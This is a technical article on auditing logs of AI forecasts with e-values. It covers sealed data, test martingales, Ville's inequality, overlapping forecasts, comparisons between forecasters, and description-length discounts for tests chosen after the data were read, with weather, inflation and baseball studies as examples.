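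An AI auditor can copy this arrangement by sealing the whole target log and designing the test on a different log that doesn't cover the same events. If the target log covers 2023, another forecaster's log from that year would reveal which deadlines slipped, but a log from 2021 would reveal few of them.

### Whether sealing wastes data

The obvious objection to sealing is that it throws away scarce data, since many auditors have no second log. In the table above, sealing half of the deadline questions cuts the chance of detecting the fault from 85 to 54 percent.

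But the 85 percent applies only to a test chosen without seeing the outcomes. An auditor who reads everything first has to correct for the search, which lowers the chance of detection. If the deadline test had been one of eight the auditor considered, Bonferroni's correction would lower the alarm threshold from 150 events to 144, and the chance of detection would be 53 percent, about the same as with half the log sealed. Someone who reads a log freely usually considers far more than eight patterns and could not say how many.

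Sealing also restricts test designers less than it seems to. They can still report existence claims from the open log. If outcomes can be kept secret, sealing only the outcomes leaves every question available for the test.

The objection is right when the auditor has a short list of tests written before anyone read the log. With two tests, the correction lowers the alarm threshold only to 148 events, and an auditor who runs both on the whole log has a 76 percent chance of detecting the fault.

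## Computing evidence from a log with e-values

Suppose the sealed part of another company's log holds 100 forecasts of 80 percent, and 68 of the events happened. The open part had led the test designers to suspect that such events really happen about 70 percent of the time, so they froze a bet on 70 percent before the custodian ran it. With the same factors as for the deadline questions, one dollar becomes

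0.875⁶⁸ × 1.5³² ≈ 49 dollars.

The bettor needs 20 dollars to reject the forecasts at the 5 percent level, so 49 dollars is more than enough.

### The test martingale

The null hypothesis is that each event happens with its stated probability, given everything known when the system made the forecast, including the outcomes of earlier entries. Write pₜ for the forecast in entry t, and yₜ for its outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Before using yₜ, the bettor fixes a number bₜ. The outcome then multiplies her capital by

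1 + bₜ(yₜ − pₜ).

A positive bₜ is a bet on "yes" and a negative one is a bet on "no". To keep her capital from going below zero, bₜ must lie between −1/(1 − pₜ) and 1/pₜ. After T entries, a bettor who started with one dollar has

M_T = [1 + b₁(y₁ − p₁)] × [1 + b₂(y₂ − p₂)] × … × [1 + b_T(y_T − p_T)].

Choosing a rival probability q is usually easier than choosing b directly. Setting b = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)) gives a factor of q/p if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. For p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, b is −0.1/0.16 = −0.625, and the factors are 0.875 and 1.5.

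The forecasts can all be different. A bettor who thinks a system is overconfident in general might move every forecast a third of the way towards 50 percent:

| Forecast p | Rival q | b | Event happened? | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | −0.625 | Yes | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| 65% | 60% | −0.220 | No | 1.143 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 80% | −3.158 | No | 4.000 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.625 | No | 0.875 | 3.50 |

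The proof that M_T is an e-value takes two steps. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of yₜ given the past is pₜ. Since the bettor has already fixed bₜ, the expected factor is 1 + bₜ(pₜ − pₜ) = 1. So whatever capital she has before an entry, she can expect to have the same amount after it. Applying this to the last entry, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first, gives

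E[M_T] = E[M_{T−1}] = … = E[M₀] = 1.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. It is called a test martingale if it starts at 1, never goes negative and is used to test a hypothesis.

The proof requires each forecast to be right given the outcomes before it, but the outcomes don't have to be independent. If a supply shortage delays one project and the system lowers its next forecasts accordingly, the bets stay fair. If the system made all the forecasts before anyone knew about the shortage, the bets are no longer fair and the method needs separate corrections.

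### Ville's inequality

The bettor may also watch her capital as she goes. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a faultless forecaster will look bad at any point:

P(M_T ≥ 1/α for some T) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has 1/α dollars. Stopping means setting every later b to zero, so her expected final capital is still 1 dollar. If she reached 1/α dollars with probability greater than α, those cases alone would bring her expected capital above α × 1/α = 1, which is impossible. With α = 0.05, she will therefore reach 20 dollars against a calibrated forecaster at most one time in 20, however long the log is.

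An auditor can thus reject the forecasts at the 5 percent level if the capital ever reached 20, even if the bettor later lost it all. The highest capital is not an e-value, because nobody knows it is the highest until the end. But *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) points out that one divided by the highest capital so far is a p-value that remains valid at any stopping time.

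### What the guarantee costs

For 68 or fewer events out of 100, the exact p-value is 0.0031, but it is valid only if the number of forecasts was fixed in advance. The e-value of 49 gives a p-value of 1/49 ≈ 0.020, which is more than six times as large but does not have that requirement.

How much data a bet needs depends on how fast it grows. If the true rate is 70 percent, the expected growth per forecast in natural logarithms is

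0.7 × ln 0.875 + 0.3 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.028.

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching 20 dollars takes about 3.0/0.028 ≈ 106 forecasts. Luck still matters a great deal after that many forecasts. A result one standard deviation below the average leaves the bettor with about 1.60 dollars, and one standard deviation above it leaves her with about 250.

Three rules for the same 100 forecasts show the cost in power:

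| Reject the forecasts if | False alarm rate | Chance of detecting a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 72 or fewer events happen | 3.4% | 70% |
| the capital ends at 20 or more | 0.6% | 45% |
| the capital reaches 20 at any point | under 3% | just under 60% |

The first rule is an ordinary fixed-sample test. The third rule needs roughly 130 forecasts to match the first rule's 70 percent power. The second rule loses much of the power because a bettor who reached 20 dollars may have less than that by the end.

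In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that e-values had similar power to standard calibration tests if the analyst could stop on reaching the threshold, and less if only the final value counted. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, a t-test usually detected differences between two forecasters more often than e-values did. But when the analyst could check the t-test at 150, 300, 450 and 600 forecasts and stop at the first significant result, its false alarm rate rose from 5 to 12 percent. An auditor who knows that a log's end point is unrelated to the results should generally prefer the fixed-sample test, but auditors can rarely be sure of this with old logs.

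### Choosing the bet

Betting on the true rate gives the fastest expected growth, and a bet that goes too far past it can lose money even though the forecaster is wrong. Suppose the forecaster says 80 percent and the true rate is 70 percent. If the bettor bets on 60 percent, the log of the e-value grows by an average of only 0.0066 per forecast, and the e-value takes about 456 forecasts to reach 20. If the bettor bets on 50 percent, the log shrinks by an average of 0.054 per forecast, so the bettor eventually loses nearly all the money.

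An auditor who doesn't know the size or direction of the error can split the dollar among several bets. Suppose that, before seeing the outcomes, the auditor puts a third each on 60, 70 and 90 percent. On the 100 sealed forecasts, a full dollar on each would become about 13.7, 49.1 and practically zero, so the split dollar becomes (13.7 + 49.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 21. This is less than half of what the best single bet would have returned, but it still passes 20. The average is a valid e-value because each bet's result is an e-value and the auditor fixed the shares in advance.

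### Walk-forward testing

The bettor can also learn from the log. In *walk-forward testing*, a learning algorithm bets on each entry in time order, using only the entries before it. Later bets can be much better informed than the first ones, and the proof above still holds because each bₜ is fixed before yₜ is used.

Suppose that the auditor of the 100 forecasts had no open log, and hence no reason to pick 70 percent. A simple algorithm could set its rival probability by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

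q = (events that happened so far + 1) / (entries so far + 2).

The strategy first bets on a probability of 1/2. If the first event happens, the capital falls to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the next bet is on 2/3. By the end, the strategy is betting on about 68 percent. Its final capital is 6.3 dollars, regardless of the order of the 68 successes. The difference between 6.3 and 49 dollars comes from having to learn the rate along the way.

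A more sensible algorithm would start near the forecast it is testing. If it begins with eight imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, its first bet matches the 80 percent forecast and leaves the capital unchanged, and it ends with 9.7 dollars. An auditor who estimated the rate from the first 50 forecasts and bet on it in the other 50 would end with about 7.3 dollars if each half had 34 successes. So walk-forward testing gains little over a split when the rate is constant. It helps more when a fault develops gradually or changes, because the algorithm keeps updating until the last entry.

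A learning rule that used the frequency so far would bet on 100 percent after an initial success, lose all its capital at the first failure, and have nothing left to bet on the rest of the log. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by placing no bets on the first ten entries and then holding back a share 1/t of the capital at entry t.

The algorithm can be much newer than the log. Someone could write it in 2026 and run it on every entry from 2023 without sealing any of them, provided nobody tuned it on that log. If its designer tried fifty learning rates on the 2023 entries and kept the best, the early bets depend on later outcomes, and the guarantee no longer holds. A language model that places the bets has the same problem if it learned the outcomes in training, even if it receives the entries one by one.

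#### Reading the path

Changes in the capital over time can show when a fault began. Suppose, as raised earlier, that a supplier updated the 2023 forecaster's model halfway through the year, and that 82 of the 100 deadline events before the update happened, but only 62 of the 100 after it. The bet on 70 percent would shrink the dollar to less than three cents by the update, then multiply it by about 1,247, ending at 32.4 dollars. An auditor who saw the date of the update in the log, but no outcomes, could have held back half the dollar until then. That half would have grown to about 624 dollars and the other half to about 16, for a total of about 640.

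The capital fell in the first half of that year, when the forecasts were good, but it also falls if the forecasts are wrong in a way that the current bet doesn't fit. A fall therefore does not show that the forecasts are good.

### Forecasts whose outcomes overlap

The simple product fails when the system makes new forecasts before the old ones have resolved. Suppose it gives ten projects an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, all on the same day, and all ten depend on one shipment. There is an 80 percent chance that all ten finish on time and a 20 percent chance that none does. Each forecast is correct. But if the bettor multiplies the ten factors, her expected capital is

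0.8 × 0.875¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 11.7

instead of 1. The second bet is no longer fair once the first outcome is known, and the product treats it as if it were.

If she instead divides her dollar equally among the ten bets, her expected total is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1 dollar. Averaging is safe however the bets depend on each other, but it is weak because the total can never exceed 1.5 dollars.

For forecasts made at regular intervals with a fixed horizon, Henzi and Ziegel, and later Arnold and colleagues, combine the two operations. Suppose a system forecasts each month's outcome three months ahead. The auditor deals the forecasts into three sequences: January, April, July and October in the first, February, May, August and November in the second, and the rest in the third. Within each sequence, every outcome is known by the time of the next forecast, so the auditor can multiply. The average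 of the three products is an e-value:

e = (1/h) × (sum of the h products),

where h is the horizon, counted in forecasting intervals.

The loss of power is severe. If the 100 sealed forecasts had a horizon of three, with the successes spread evenly, each of the three sequences would have a third of the data. Each sequence's product, and therefore their average, would be about 3.7, the cube root of 49.

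#### Stopping early

With overlapping forecasts, the auditor also loses the freedom to stop at any moment. Some bets are always pending, and recent news may already suggest how they will turn out. A bettor who stops when the pending bets look bad leaves out losses she has already incurred. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) treats the general problem, in which bettors act on different sets of information. It shows that an auditor can combine such bettors' results after applying a function called an adjuster to them, and that in a certain sense an adjuster is necessary.

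Arnold and colleagues describe two repairs for fixed horizons. The first takes the highest value that each of the h products has reached, averages these values, and divides the average by e × ln h, where e is Euler's number, 2.718. The divisor is about 3.0 for a horizon of three and about 6.8 for a horizon of twelve, so for a test at the 5 percent level the average has to reach about 60 or 135 instead of 20.

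The second repair, which Henzi and Ziegel used, assumes that every pending bet will turn out as badly as possible. It suits cautious bets, which raise the threshold only slightly. With the bet on 70 percent, the worst factor is 0.875, so the threshold rises from 20 to 20/0.875 ≈ 22.9. With a bold bet on 20 percent against a forecast of 80 percent, the worst factor is 0.25, so the threshold rises to 80.

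A retroactive auditor can often avoid both penalties. The average of the products is valid even if somebody stopped recording because of the results, as long as the auditor includes the bets that were pending when recording stopped. By 2026, nearly all the outcomes pending at the end of 2023 are known, so the auditor only has to look them up.

Most AI forecast logs mix questions that resolve in a week with questions that resolve in a year, so no single h fits the whole log. The auditor can still group the forecasts into sequences in which the system made each forecast only after the previous question closed, then multiply the e-values within each sequence and average the products across sequences. The closing date must be the latest possible one under the question's wording. Using the actual resolution date would let outcomes influence the sequences, because a question about a launch resolves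 early if the launch happens early.

### Two studies of weather and inflation forecasts

Weather and inflation forecasts usually give a distribution instead of a single probability. To test them, an analyst notes where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecast gave a 30 percent chance of a temperature below 12 degrees and it turned out to be exactly 12, the outcome has position 0.30. For calibrated forecasts, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many positions near both ends mean the forecasts were too narrow, and too many near the middle mean they were too wide. The bettor learns the shape of the distribution of past positions and bets that it will continue.

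Arnold and colleagues applied this method to forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain at 22 German weather stations, one to three days ahead. They fitted the statistical corrections to data up to 2008 and tested them on about 1,870 days per station between 2009 and March 2014. They used the first year of the test period only to train the betting strategy.

For next-day wind gusts at Schwerin, the positions looked nearly even over the whole period because the forecasts were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other afterwards, and the two errors largely cancelled out. The capital stood above 10 million at the end of 2011 but ended close to zero. By Ville's inequality, that peak is enough to reject calibration, with a p-value below one in 10 million.

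Next-day temperature forecasts for the island of Helgoland had a seasonal fault. The bettor's capital grew mostly in the first half of each year, when temperatures were often higher than forecast. The forecasters had fitted their model separately to April–September and October–March, a split that missed this pattern. The timing of the growth revealed the fault and suggested how to fix the model.

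*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, August 2026) is a similar study of consumer price inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The researchers ran nine forecasting models at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. For each month, they refitted the models to the data up to that month, so the forecasts are reconstructions rather than old records. They used the first 40 percent of each region's data only for training, which left 470 monthly forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area.

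At the one-month horizon, where outcomes do not overlap, the e-values sometimes disagreed sharply with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard fixed-sample test of whether the positions are evenly spread.

| One-month forecasts | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | What the e-value did |
|---|---|---|
| US, dynamic factor model | 0.97 | Reached about 10⁴ in the 1990s, then fell |
| Euro area, dynamic factor model | 0.815 | Stayed near 1 until late 2022, then reached about 10⁷ |
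| US, random forest | close to 0 | Reached about 10¹⁴ |
| Euro area, random forest | 0.004 | Rose to 100, then spent most of the period below 1 |

A dynamic factor model summarises many economic series in a few common trends, and a random forest averages many decision trees. In the first row, errors again cancel out, because the US forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. In the euro area, the model did well until the inflation surge after the pandemic, and a test over the whole period averaged that failure with twelve good years. The last row shows a weakness of the betting test. The fixed-sample test detected that the random forest's ranges were too wide overall, while the bettor kept losing what she had gained.

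Nine models, three regions and four horizons make 108 tests. With a threshold of 100, about one could be expected to reject by chance if every model were calibrated. E-values of 10⁷ are much too large for chance to explain. At longer horizons the e-values often lost power, as expected with up to twelve separate sequences. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test sometimes rejected at those horizons, but it assumes independent outcomes, so its p-values for overlapping forecasts are hard to trust.

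The method extends to forecasts of many quantities at once, such as wind speeds across a map. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) reduces each forecast to one interpretable number, such as the average over the map or the variation across it, and tests that number's calibration.

### Comparing two forecasters

An auditor may care more about whether a system was better than its predecessor than about whether it was calibrated. Henzi and Ziegel test this by betting as well. Suppose the old system predicted 80 percent and the new one 60 percent. Under the Brier score, the old system has the better expected score exactly when the true probability is above the midpoint, 70 percent. To test the claim that the old system is at least as good, the bettor therefore bets against 70 percent. If she chooses 65 percent, for example, the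 factors are 0.65/0.70 ≈ 0.93 if the event happens and 0.35/0.30 ≈ 1.17 if it does not.

If a rival had said 60 percent for each of the 100 sealed forecasts, this bet would end at about 0.90. So the log that gave an e-value of 49 against the system's 80 percent gives no evidence that the rival's forecasts would have been better. The observed 68 percent is closer to 60 than to 80, but it is too close to the midpoint of 70 to show which forecast was better.

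Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Choe and Ramdas illustrate the drawback of such a strict hypothesis with a forecaster that is much worse than its rival six days a week and slightly better on Sundays. The rival is not always at least as good, so a powerful test will eventually reject the null hypothesis, and a careless reader will conclude that the Sunday forecaster is better overall. Choe and Ramdas instead test which forecaster is better on average. Their method works for any bounded score and makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise.

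Both teams analysed the same rain forecasts for airports in Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. At Frankfurt, Henzi and Ziegel's e-value for one method over a simpler one was about 160 billion, while Choe and Ramdas's e-value for the same pair did not reach their threshold of 20. Henzi and Ziegel's result shows that the method was better on at least some days between 2012 and 2017. Choe and Ramdas tested whether it was better on average, which is much harder to establish, and their result leaves that question open. The method may well have been better on average, since a fixed-sample test of the average gave a p-value of 0.02.

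*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) builds on the same e-values to compare more than two forecasters, and applies the method to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

### The size of an error

An e-value of 49 does not measure how overconfident a system was, because a tiny error in a long log can give a larger e-value than a serious one in a short log. To estimate the size of the error, an auditor can use a *confidence sequence*, which has one interval for each point in the log. With 95 percent probability, all of these intervals contain the true value. An ordinary confidence interval has that probability of containing the true value only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

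The bets also give an interval for the chance that an event happens, assuming that all 100 events had the same chance r. A bettor who learns by Laplace's rule bets against every possible r, and the interval contains the values at which she has less than 20 dollars. With 68 successes, it runs from about 52 to 81 percent, while an ordinary exact interval runs from about 58 to 77 percent. The wider interval includes the stated 80 percent because the learning bettor made only 6.3 dollars against it, although the bet on 70 percent rejected it.

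Choe and Ramdas drop the assumption of a constant rate and estimate the average difference in score between two forecasters. After t forecasts, their interval is

observed average difference ± u(V)/t.

V is the sum of the squared gaps between each score difference and the average of the earlier ones, so erratic differences widen the interval. The function u grows slightly faster than the square root of V, and this extra growth keeps the interval valid no matter when someone looks at it.

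They applied it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the win probabilities published by the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by betting odds. The e-value in favour of the odds was 2,979. The interval for FiveThirtyEight's average disadvantage on the Brier score ran from 0.0006 to 0.0027. Forecasting 50 percent for every game would have trailed the odds by 0.007 to 0.011.

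## Discounting tests chosen with knowledge of the log

Many logs have no sealed part. The company may have read all 2,000 entries of its 2023 log before an auditor arrives, and the auditor may then read them too. A test written after that can still provide evidence, but only at a discount. Calculating the discount requires a list of possible tests and their weights, fixed by someone who did not know the outcomes.

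### One dollar spread over every test

In the previous section, an auditor who did not know the true rate split a dollar among bets on 60, 70 and 90 percent. An auditor can split a dollar among a thousand tests in the same way, or even among infinitely many. Let test i have the weight wᵢ and the e-value eᵢ, and let the weights sum to at most 1. The combined payout is

M = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

This is an e-value, because if the null hypothesis is true,

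E[M] = w₁E[e₁] + w₂E[e₂] + w₃E[e₃] + … ≤ w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + … ≤ 1.

The auditor then reads the log and picks test k, for any reason. No term in the sum M is negative, so wₖeₖ never exceeds M, which is a valid e-value. The auditor can therefore report wₖeₖ, even after picking the test with the largest discounted result, and however much the tests overlap.

Suppose the auditor had read the log and then chosen the test that gave the previous section's e-value of 49 from 1,000 equally weighted tests. The auditor could report only 49/1,000 ≈ 0.05, which is no evidence against the forecaster. To reach 20 after the discount, the test would have needed an e-value of 20,000.

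The weights don't have to be equal. If the auditor had given half the total weight to ten tests that looked promising in advance, each would have a weight of 1/20, and a result of 49 from one of them would become 2.45. The other 990 tests would lose only about half their weight. An auditor who can run the whole list should report M itself, because it adds up the results of similar tests. With equal weights, if 100 of the 1,000 tests select nearly the same questions and each returns 49, M is at least 4.9.

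Ramdas and Wang show that if a rule for combining a fixed number of e-values is valid however the e-values depend on each other, some weighted average of those e-values and the constant 1 always gives at least as large a result. An auditor who can simulate the whole search from the stated probabilities can sometimes do better, because the simulation accounts for how the tests overlap.

*Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives a counterpart for p-values. If learning which test the analyst chose never makes any possible dataset more than 2ᵏ times as likely as before, dividing the significance level by 2ᵏ keeps the false alarm rate at or below its intended value. For k = 10, a level of 5 percent becomes about 0.005 percent. The correction depends on how much the choice reveals about the data, not on the test's length.

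### Charging by the bit

A language for writing tests can cover far more of what an auditor might think of than a list of 1,000 tests can. A test whose description is L bits long gets the weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the evidence.

By *Kraft's inequality*, these weights sum to at most 1 if no complete description is the beginning of another, for example because every description ends with a stop marker. If coin tosses determine each bit, the chance of producing a particular description of L bits is 2^−L. The tosses can produce at most one complete description, so these chances sum to at most 1.

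The auditor doesn't have to find the shortest description of a test. A longer description gives the test a smaller weight, which makes the result more conservative.

Evidence can be measured in bits too, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the e-value. The discount then becomes a subtraction.

| Test | Evidence | Charge | E-value after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the 20 misses | 72.2 bits | 75.5 bits | 0.1 |
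| Odd and even days | 100 bits | 10 bits | 10²⁷ |
| One of 1,000 tests, e-value 49 | 5.6 bits | 10 bits | 0.05 |

The first row is the hindsight test that turned one dollar into 5 × 10²¹ against a faultless forecaster. To describe it, the auditor needs log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits for the number of misses, which can be anything from 0 to 100, and another 68.9 bits to identify which 20 of the 100 forecasts missed, since there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ possibilities. The description is 3.3 bits longer than the log₂ of the test's payoff, so the discounted payoff is 2^−3.3 ≈ 0.1 dollars. A bettor who learned by Laplace's rule would have ended with exactly the same amount, because that rule gives this sequence of outcomes a probability of 2^−75.5.

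In the second row, an event happens every other day while the forecaster keeps saying 50 percent. A bettor who stakes everything on "yes" on odd days and "no" on even days doubles her money 100 times, which counts as 100 bits of evidence. If the language contains 1,024 equally weighted calendar rules, such as "odd days" or "Mondays", the discount for this rule is 10 bits. In a less suitable language, where the rule is the program text `day%2==1` plus a stop character at eight bits per character, the discount is 72 bits. That still leaves 28 bits, or an e-value of about 270 million. The discount applies only once, so another 100 days of the same pattern would add a full 100 bits.

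Numbers inside a test also take bits to specify. In the log where 68 of 100 events happened, a bet on 70 percent gives 49 and a bet on 68 percent gives 54, a gain of 0.14 bits. But choosing among 100 percentages instead of ten round ones takes 3.3 more bits, so the extra precision isn't worth it. *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes* (Potapov and Kalnishkan, 2026) proves a related result about null hypotheses. For a count out of n trials, a grid of about √n probabilities can replace all possible ones with the loss of a constant factor. Potapov and Kalnishkan see results like this as support for the *minimum description length* principle, which judges a model by the combined length of its description and the data encoded with it.

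### How much data a test needs

When forecasts of 80 percent come true 70 percent of the time, the best bet earns about 0.0406 bits per forecast, which is the growth rate from the previous section converted to bits. Each bit of description therefore costs about 25 more forecasts. To end at 20 dollars after paying for L bits, the auditor needs about

n = (L + log₂ 20) / 0.0406

forecasts. A test fixed in advance needs 106, as before, but a 10-bit test needs 352 and a 30-bit test 845. These figures assume average luck, so a prudent auditor would want more. A cleverer bet cannot lower the price, because, as Ramdas and Wang prove for independent data, no valid bet has a faster long-run growth rate.

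The events in the deadline questions happened 72 percent of the time, so each bit of evidence takes about 40 forecasts. The e-value of 32.4 amounts to 5.0 bits, and the 5 percent level requires 4.3. That leaves 0.7 bits to describe the test, less than the 1 bit needed to choose between two equally weighted tests. If the auditor found the deadline pattern by reading the log, the result is not significant after discounting. With a 30-bit description, the auditor would need nearly 1,400 deadline questions instead of 200. When the log is small, sealing half of it requires far fewer extra forecasts. Discounting is better suited to logs with tens of thousands of entries, and to faults so large that the discount hardly matters.

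### A test that contains all the others

*Algorithmic randomness*, a branch of mathematics that grew out of Andrei Kolmogorov's work in the 1960s, takes the same idea to its limit. It studies what it means for a single sequence of outcomes to look random. According to *E-values* (2019), Per Martin-Löf introduced an algorithmic version of p-values in 1966, and Leonid Levin introduced an algorithmic version of e-values in 1976.

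The central result is that there is a *universal test*, which is at least as strong as every other test in a very large class, up to a constant factor. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures*, construct it as follows:

1. List every program that might compute an e-value from a sequence of outcomes.
2. Run all the programs side by side. Each produces a rising series of lower bounds on its e-value.
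3. Before accepting a new bound from a program, check that its expected value under the forecaster's probabilities is below 2. If the check fails, ignore the program from then on.
4. Multiply the accepted values of program number i by 1/2^(i+2), and add up the results for all the programs.

Each program contributes a function with an expected value of at most 2, and the weights sum to at most 1/2, so their weighted sum is an e-value. If a valid test is number 20 on the list, the universal test always gives at least 1/2²², or about one four-millionth, of that test's e-value.

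A test written in 2026 is a program, so it was already on this list in 2023, although nobody had thought of it yet. So in principle, the universal test includes every later test that a program can carry out.

Bienvenu and colleagues also express the universal test through the length of descriptions. For a record of outcomes x, let P(x) be the probability the forecaster gave it, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the universal test is the largest value that

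−log₂ P(x) − K(x)

reaches as the record grows. The hindsight test leads to the same subtraction. The forecaster's probabilities imply 72.2 bits for the 100 outcomes, and spelling the outcomes out takes 75.5. The forecaster is in trouble if someone can describe the outcomes in far fewer bits than the forecasts imply.

#### Why nobody can compute it

An auditor who runs the programs on the list can watch the total rise but can never know that it has stopped. If the total is 3 after a year, a program that is still running may add a billion the next day, or it may run forever and add nothing, and there is no general method for telling which. A large total is therefore strong evidence against the forecaster, but the auditor can never treat a small total as a final pass.

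The theorem covers the tests that a program can approximate from below, which are one-sided in the same way. Potapov and Kalnishkan consider this restriction very mild, since it means that if a test rejects a hypothesis, sufficiently precise data will eventually show the rejection.

The best possible weights, called universal weights, also cannot be computed. They are at least as large as any computable weights, up to a constant factor. Vovk (2026) notes in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* that the weight remaining beyond position n on such a list shrinks to zero more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. An auditor who wanted to cover 99 percent of the weight would therefore have no computable rule for how far down the list to go.

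Theorems about universal tests are hard to use on a real log because they hold only up to unspecified constants. A constant of 2³⁰ would reduce an e-value of a billion to about 1. Vovk argues in *Non-algorithmic theory of randomness* (2019) that these constants keep the results of the algorithmic theory of randomness from being strictly applicable in practice. He restates some of the results for ordinary e-values, without the constants, provided the analyst chooses the e-value in advance.

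#### What an auditor can still do

Any partial total is a valid e-value, since it never exceeds the full one. An auditor can therefore choose a small programming language and a time limit, and run every test that fits. There are at most about a million tests of 20 bits, and running each for one second takes 12 days on a single processor. All the weights are known, so the total has no unknown constant.

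A file compressor can also serve as a test. Suppose a program that existed before 2023 compresses the outcomes x into a file of C bits, and no complete file it can produce is the beginning of another. Then 2^(−log₂ P(x) − C) is an e-value by Kraft's inequality. General-purpose compressors are poor at finding patterns that depend on what a question says, but they can find repetition that nobody thought to look for.

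### Objections to the choice of language

Whether a test is short depends on the language it is written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses this problem for a method that predicts by giving more weight to shorter programs. After ten zeros, we would like the method to predict another zero. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But in a language with unusual basic commands, the second program can be shorter, and the method would then predict a one.

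Changing the language changes the length of any description by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This bound helps little for a log of ordinary size, because at 25 forecasts per bit, a 1,000-bit translator corresponds to about 25,000 forecasts. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that for short sequences one can always choose a language that yields any predicted continuation one likes.

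The discounted e-value is valid in any language that the auditor fixes without knowledge of the outcomes, because the proof requires only that the weights sum to at most 1. A bad language makes real faults harder to find but doesn't create false evidence. A predictor, by contrast, needs a good language to make good predictions.

That still gives power to whoever chooses the language. A company could propose one in which embarrassing tests take hundreds of bits to describe. If the company and a critic each supply a language, and each language gets half the weight, every test needs at most one bit more than in the language that describes it more briefly.

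This does not guarantee that auditors will agree. In the theory of prediction, the forecasts from different languages converge as data accumulates, but Neth shows that computable approximations to them do not always converge. Auditors can use only computable methods, so a longer log may not settle a dispute between two of them. There is also no obvious neutral language. Requiring a short translator into some reference language only moves the choice to the reference language, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

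#### Languages invented after the outcomes

Someone who knows the outcomes can design a language with the answer built in. In an extreme case, the language has a one-bit command for "the 20 forecasts that missed". The hindsight test then takes 1 bit to describe instead of 75.5, so it keeps 71 of its 72 bits after the discount.

A milder version is harder to notice. Suppose an auditor knows that there were 20 misses and proposes a language in which every list has exactly 20 entries. This sounds natural, since 100 forecasts of 80 percent should produce about 20 misses. The language saves the 6.7 bits needed to state the number of misses, which raises the result from 0.1 to 10. The 10 would be a legitimate e-value if somebody had fixed this language beforehand, because a calibrated forecaster has exactly 20 misses only about one time in ten.

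The remedy is to write the test in a language that is older than the outcomes, such as a dated release of a programming language with its standard library and a dictionary from the same year. An auditor who prefers a newer language can use it if the length of its full definition in the old language is added to the length of the test. Any tables the test uses must also be older than the outcomes or be counted in its length. Otherwise, a list of companies that went bankrupt in 2024 would let a short test pick out many missed deadlines.

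An auditor who knows the outcomes can also pick whichever old language gives the result they want. If there are 1,000 plausible languages, choosing among them adds about 10 bits to the discount. Nobody can count the plausible languages exactly, so the size of this discount is partly a judgement. The auditor can avoid the problem by adopting a standard that someone else published before the outcomes.

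### Tests that call a large language model

"Ask the model whether this deadline looks unrealistic" is a short instruction, but the model that carries it out might have 100 billion weights, which take up 1.6 trillion bits when stored at 16 bits each. If the auditor's discount had to count those bits, no realistic log would be long enough to overcome it.

As with a programming language, the auditor can treat a model as part of the language if its training ended before the outcomes, and base the penalty only on the prompt. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of penalty for a different purpose, to bound how much worse a tuned prompt can do on new data than on the data used to tune it. The penalty depends on the prompt's probability under a language model, so natural phrases are penalized less than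 strange ones. This penalty fits the scheme above because the probabilities of all complete texts sum to at most 1.

One experiment tested prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. A set of handwritten prompts had an error rate of 24.3 percent on the data used to choose them and 25.6 percent on new images. The upper limit on the error rate for new images was 31.9 percent with a penalty based on a language model, compared with 44.8 percent when every word fragment carried the same penalty.

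*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports penalties for prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify hate speech. In the table, we convert these penalties to bits, assuming they are natural logarithms, and list how many forecasts would be needed to offset each one at about 25 forecasts per bit.

| Prompt | Text shown to the pricing model first | Price in bits | Extra forecasts |
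|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | A description of the task | 25 | 620 |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | A description of the task | 39 | 960 |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | Nothing | 57 | 1,400 |
| A 30-word question with a detailed definition | A description of the task | 120 | 3,000 |

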